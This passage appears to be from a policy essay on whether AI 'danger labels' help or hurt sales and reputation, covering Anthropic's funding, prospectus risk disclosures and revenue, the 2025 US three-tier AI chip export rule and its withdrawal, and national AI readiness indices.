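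Investors weren't put off either. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June, according to thezvi, and Mint reports that its share sale could value it at $2 trillion. If danger attracts investors, we would expect Anthropic to emphasise it in its prospectus, but readers disagree about whether it does. Nolan describes "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". thezvi thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. A prospectus is weak evidence in any case, because companies list serious risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

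Talking about danger has also had drawbacks for Anthropic. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear the Pentagon case, citing the company's own statements about the threats from advanced AI (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Officials who had heard for months how powerful Mythos was may also have been quicker to block it in June. Apart from the label, Anthropic's safeguards have a drawback too. The company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy has "real costs" with customers.

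Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. This is consistent with the theory that danger labels work as advertising, but it doesn't show that the labels caused the growth. A more capable model is both more likely to get a danger label and easier to sell, so labels and higher sales would go together even if no customer had heard of the labels.

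| Assumed effect of the label on sales | Revenue without the label | Growth without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Added 5% | $16.0 billion | 38% |
| None | $16.8 billion | 45% |
| Cost 5% | $17.7 billion | 53% |

Anthropic grows quickly in all three cases, so we can't use its growth to determine which is right. The effects are invented, but a 5% change in sales would be worth about $800 million to $900 million in one quarter, and we still couldn't detect it in total sales.

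The 45% was a slowdown for Anthropic. A sceptic could blame danger labels for the slowdown, but would have no better evidence than the labels' supporters have. thezvi attributes it mainly to unpopular models and strong competition, including from Astra, and also mentions the data policy and the season. OpenAI's sales after its announcement would be no easier to interpret, because the company began releasing Astra two days later. An experiment could isolate the effect of a label by showing buyers the same model and test results, and telling only half of them that the developer considers the model dangerous.

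### Three tiers of countries, for four months

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced a rule that sorted countries by how many advanced AI chips they could buy. The United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, faced few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most others, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could each buy up to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with some ways to exceed that cap.

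The tiers mostly reflected how far the US government trusted a country to keep chips and models out of China's hands. They didn't measure the danger of the country's own AI, so Switzerland's place in the middle tier isn't evidence about the safety of Swiss models.

Most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was withdrawing the rule and wouldn't enforce it. Countries had therefore spent four months in a public tier without any cap in force. No other case here comes closer to a label without its restriction, although buyers expected the caps and may have acted early. A data-centre company that chose Germany over Poland in March 2025 might have been worried about its chip supply in 2026 rather than Poland's status.

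The clearest reactions were diplomatic. Two European commissioners objected as soon as the rule came out, because it put some EU members in the top tier and others in the middle. When the Commerce Department withdrew the rule, it said that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have damaged relations with them. The new administration had reason to exaggerate the harm from its predecessor's policy, but the European objections came before any chip order could have been refused.

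Effects on investment are harder to trace, because data centres take years to plan and build. The United Arab Emirates, which had been in the middle tier, announced plans with the United States on 15 May for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The timing suggests that withdrawing the caps mattered, or at least that the old tier left no lasting stigma. But the two governments must have begun negotiating while the tiers still existed, so the UAE's tier evidently didn't prevent the talks.

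### Readiness is not risk

Country indices of AI impose no restrictions on the countries they rank, and the best-known ones rank readiness or governance. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, has published its Government AI Readiness Index since 2017. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators to score 188 governments on their readiness to use AI in public services, and ranked the United States first. The first Global Index on Responsible AI, also from 2024, covered 138 countries and ranked the Netherlands first. Its scores were based on laws and policies, what governments did to carry them out, and the work of universities, companies and campaign groups.

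A country with no AI industry and no AI policy would score poorly on both indices, even though its AI would pose little danger to anyone. The United States scores well on readiness partly because its companies build the most capable, and potentially most dangerous, systems. A low score on either index therefore doesn't give investors or foreign governments a reason to treat a country as a threat.

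No study seems to have shown that either index changes investment, aid or policy. A correlation between readiness scores and investment wouldn't show this, because the readiness index counts AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion, so investment raises the score. A new national AI strategy wouldn't show it either, because although governments gain points for publishing one, many would have written one anyway. Stronger evidence would be a government that adopted the measures an index counts and neglected equally useful ones it leaves out, as India seems to have done with the Doing Business ranking.

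The effect of these scores on aid would be easier to trace if a donor wrote one of them into its rules, as the Millennium Challenge Corporation did with a Doing Business indicator, but no major donor is known to have done so. A change in an index's formula would also help, just as Moody's change of scale helped in tracing the effect of credit ratings.
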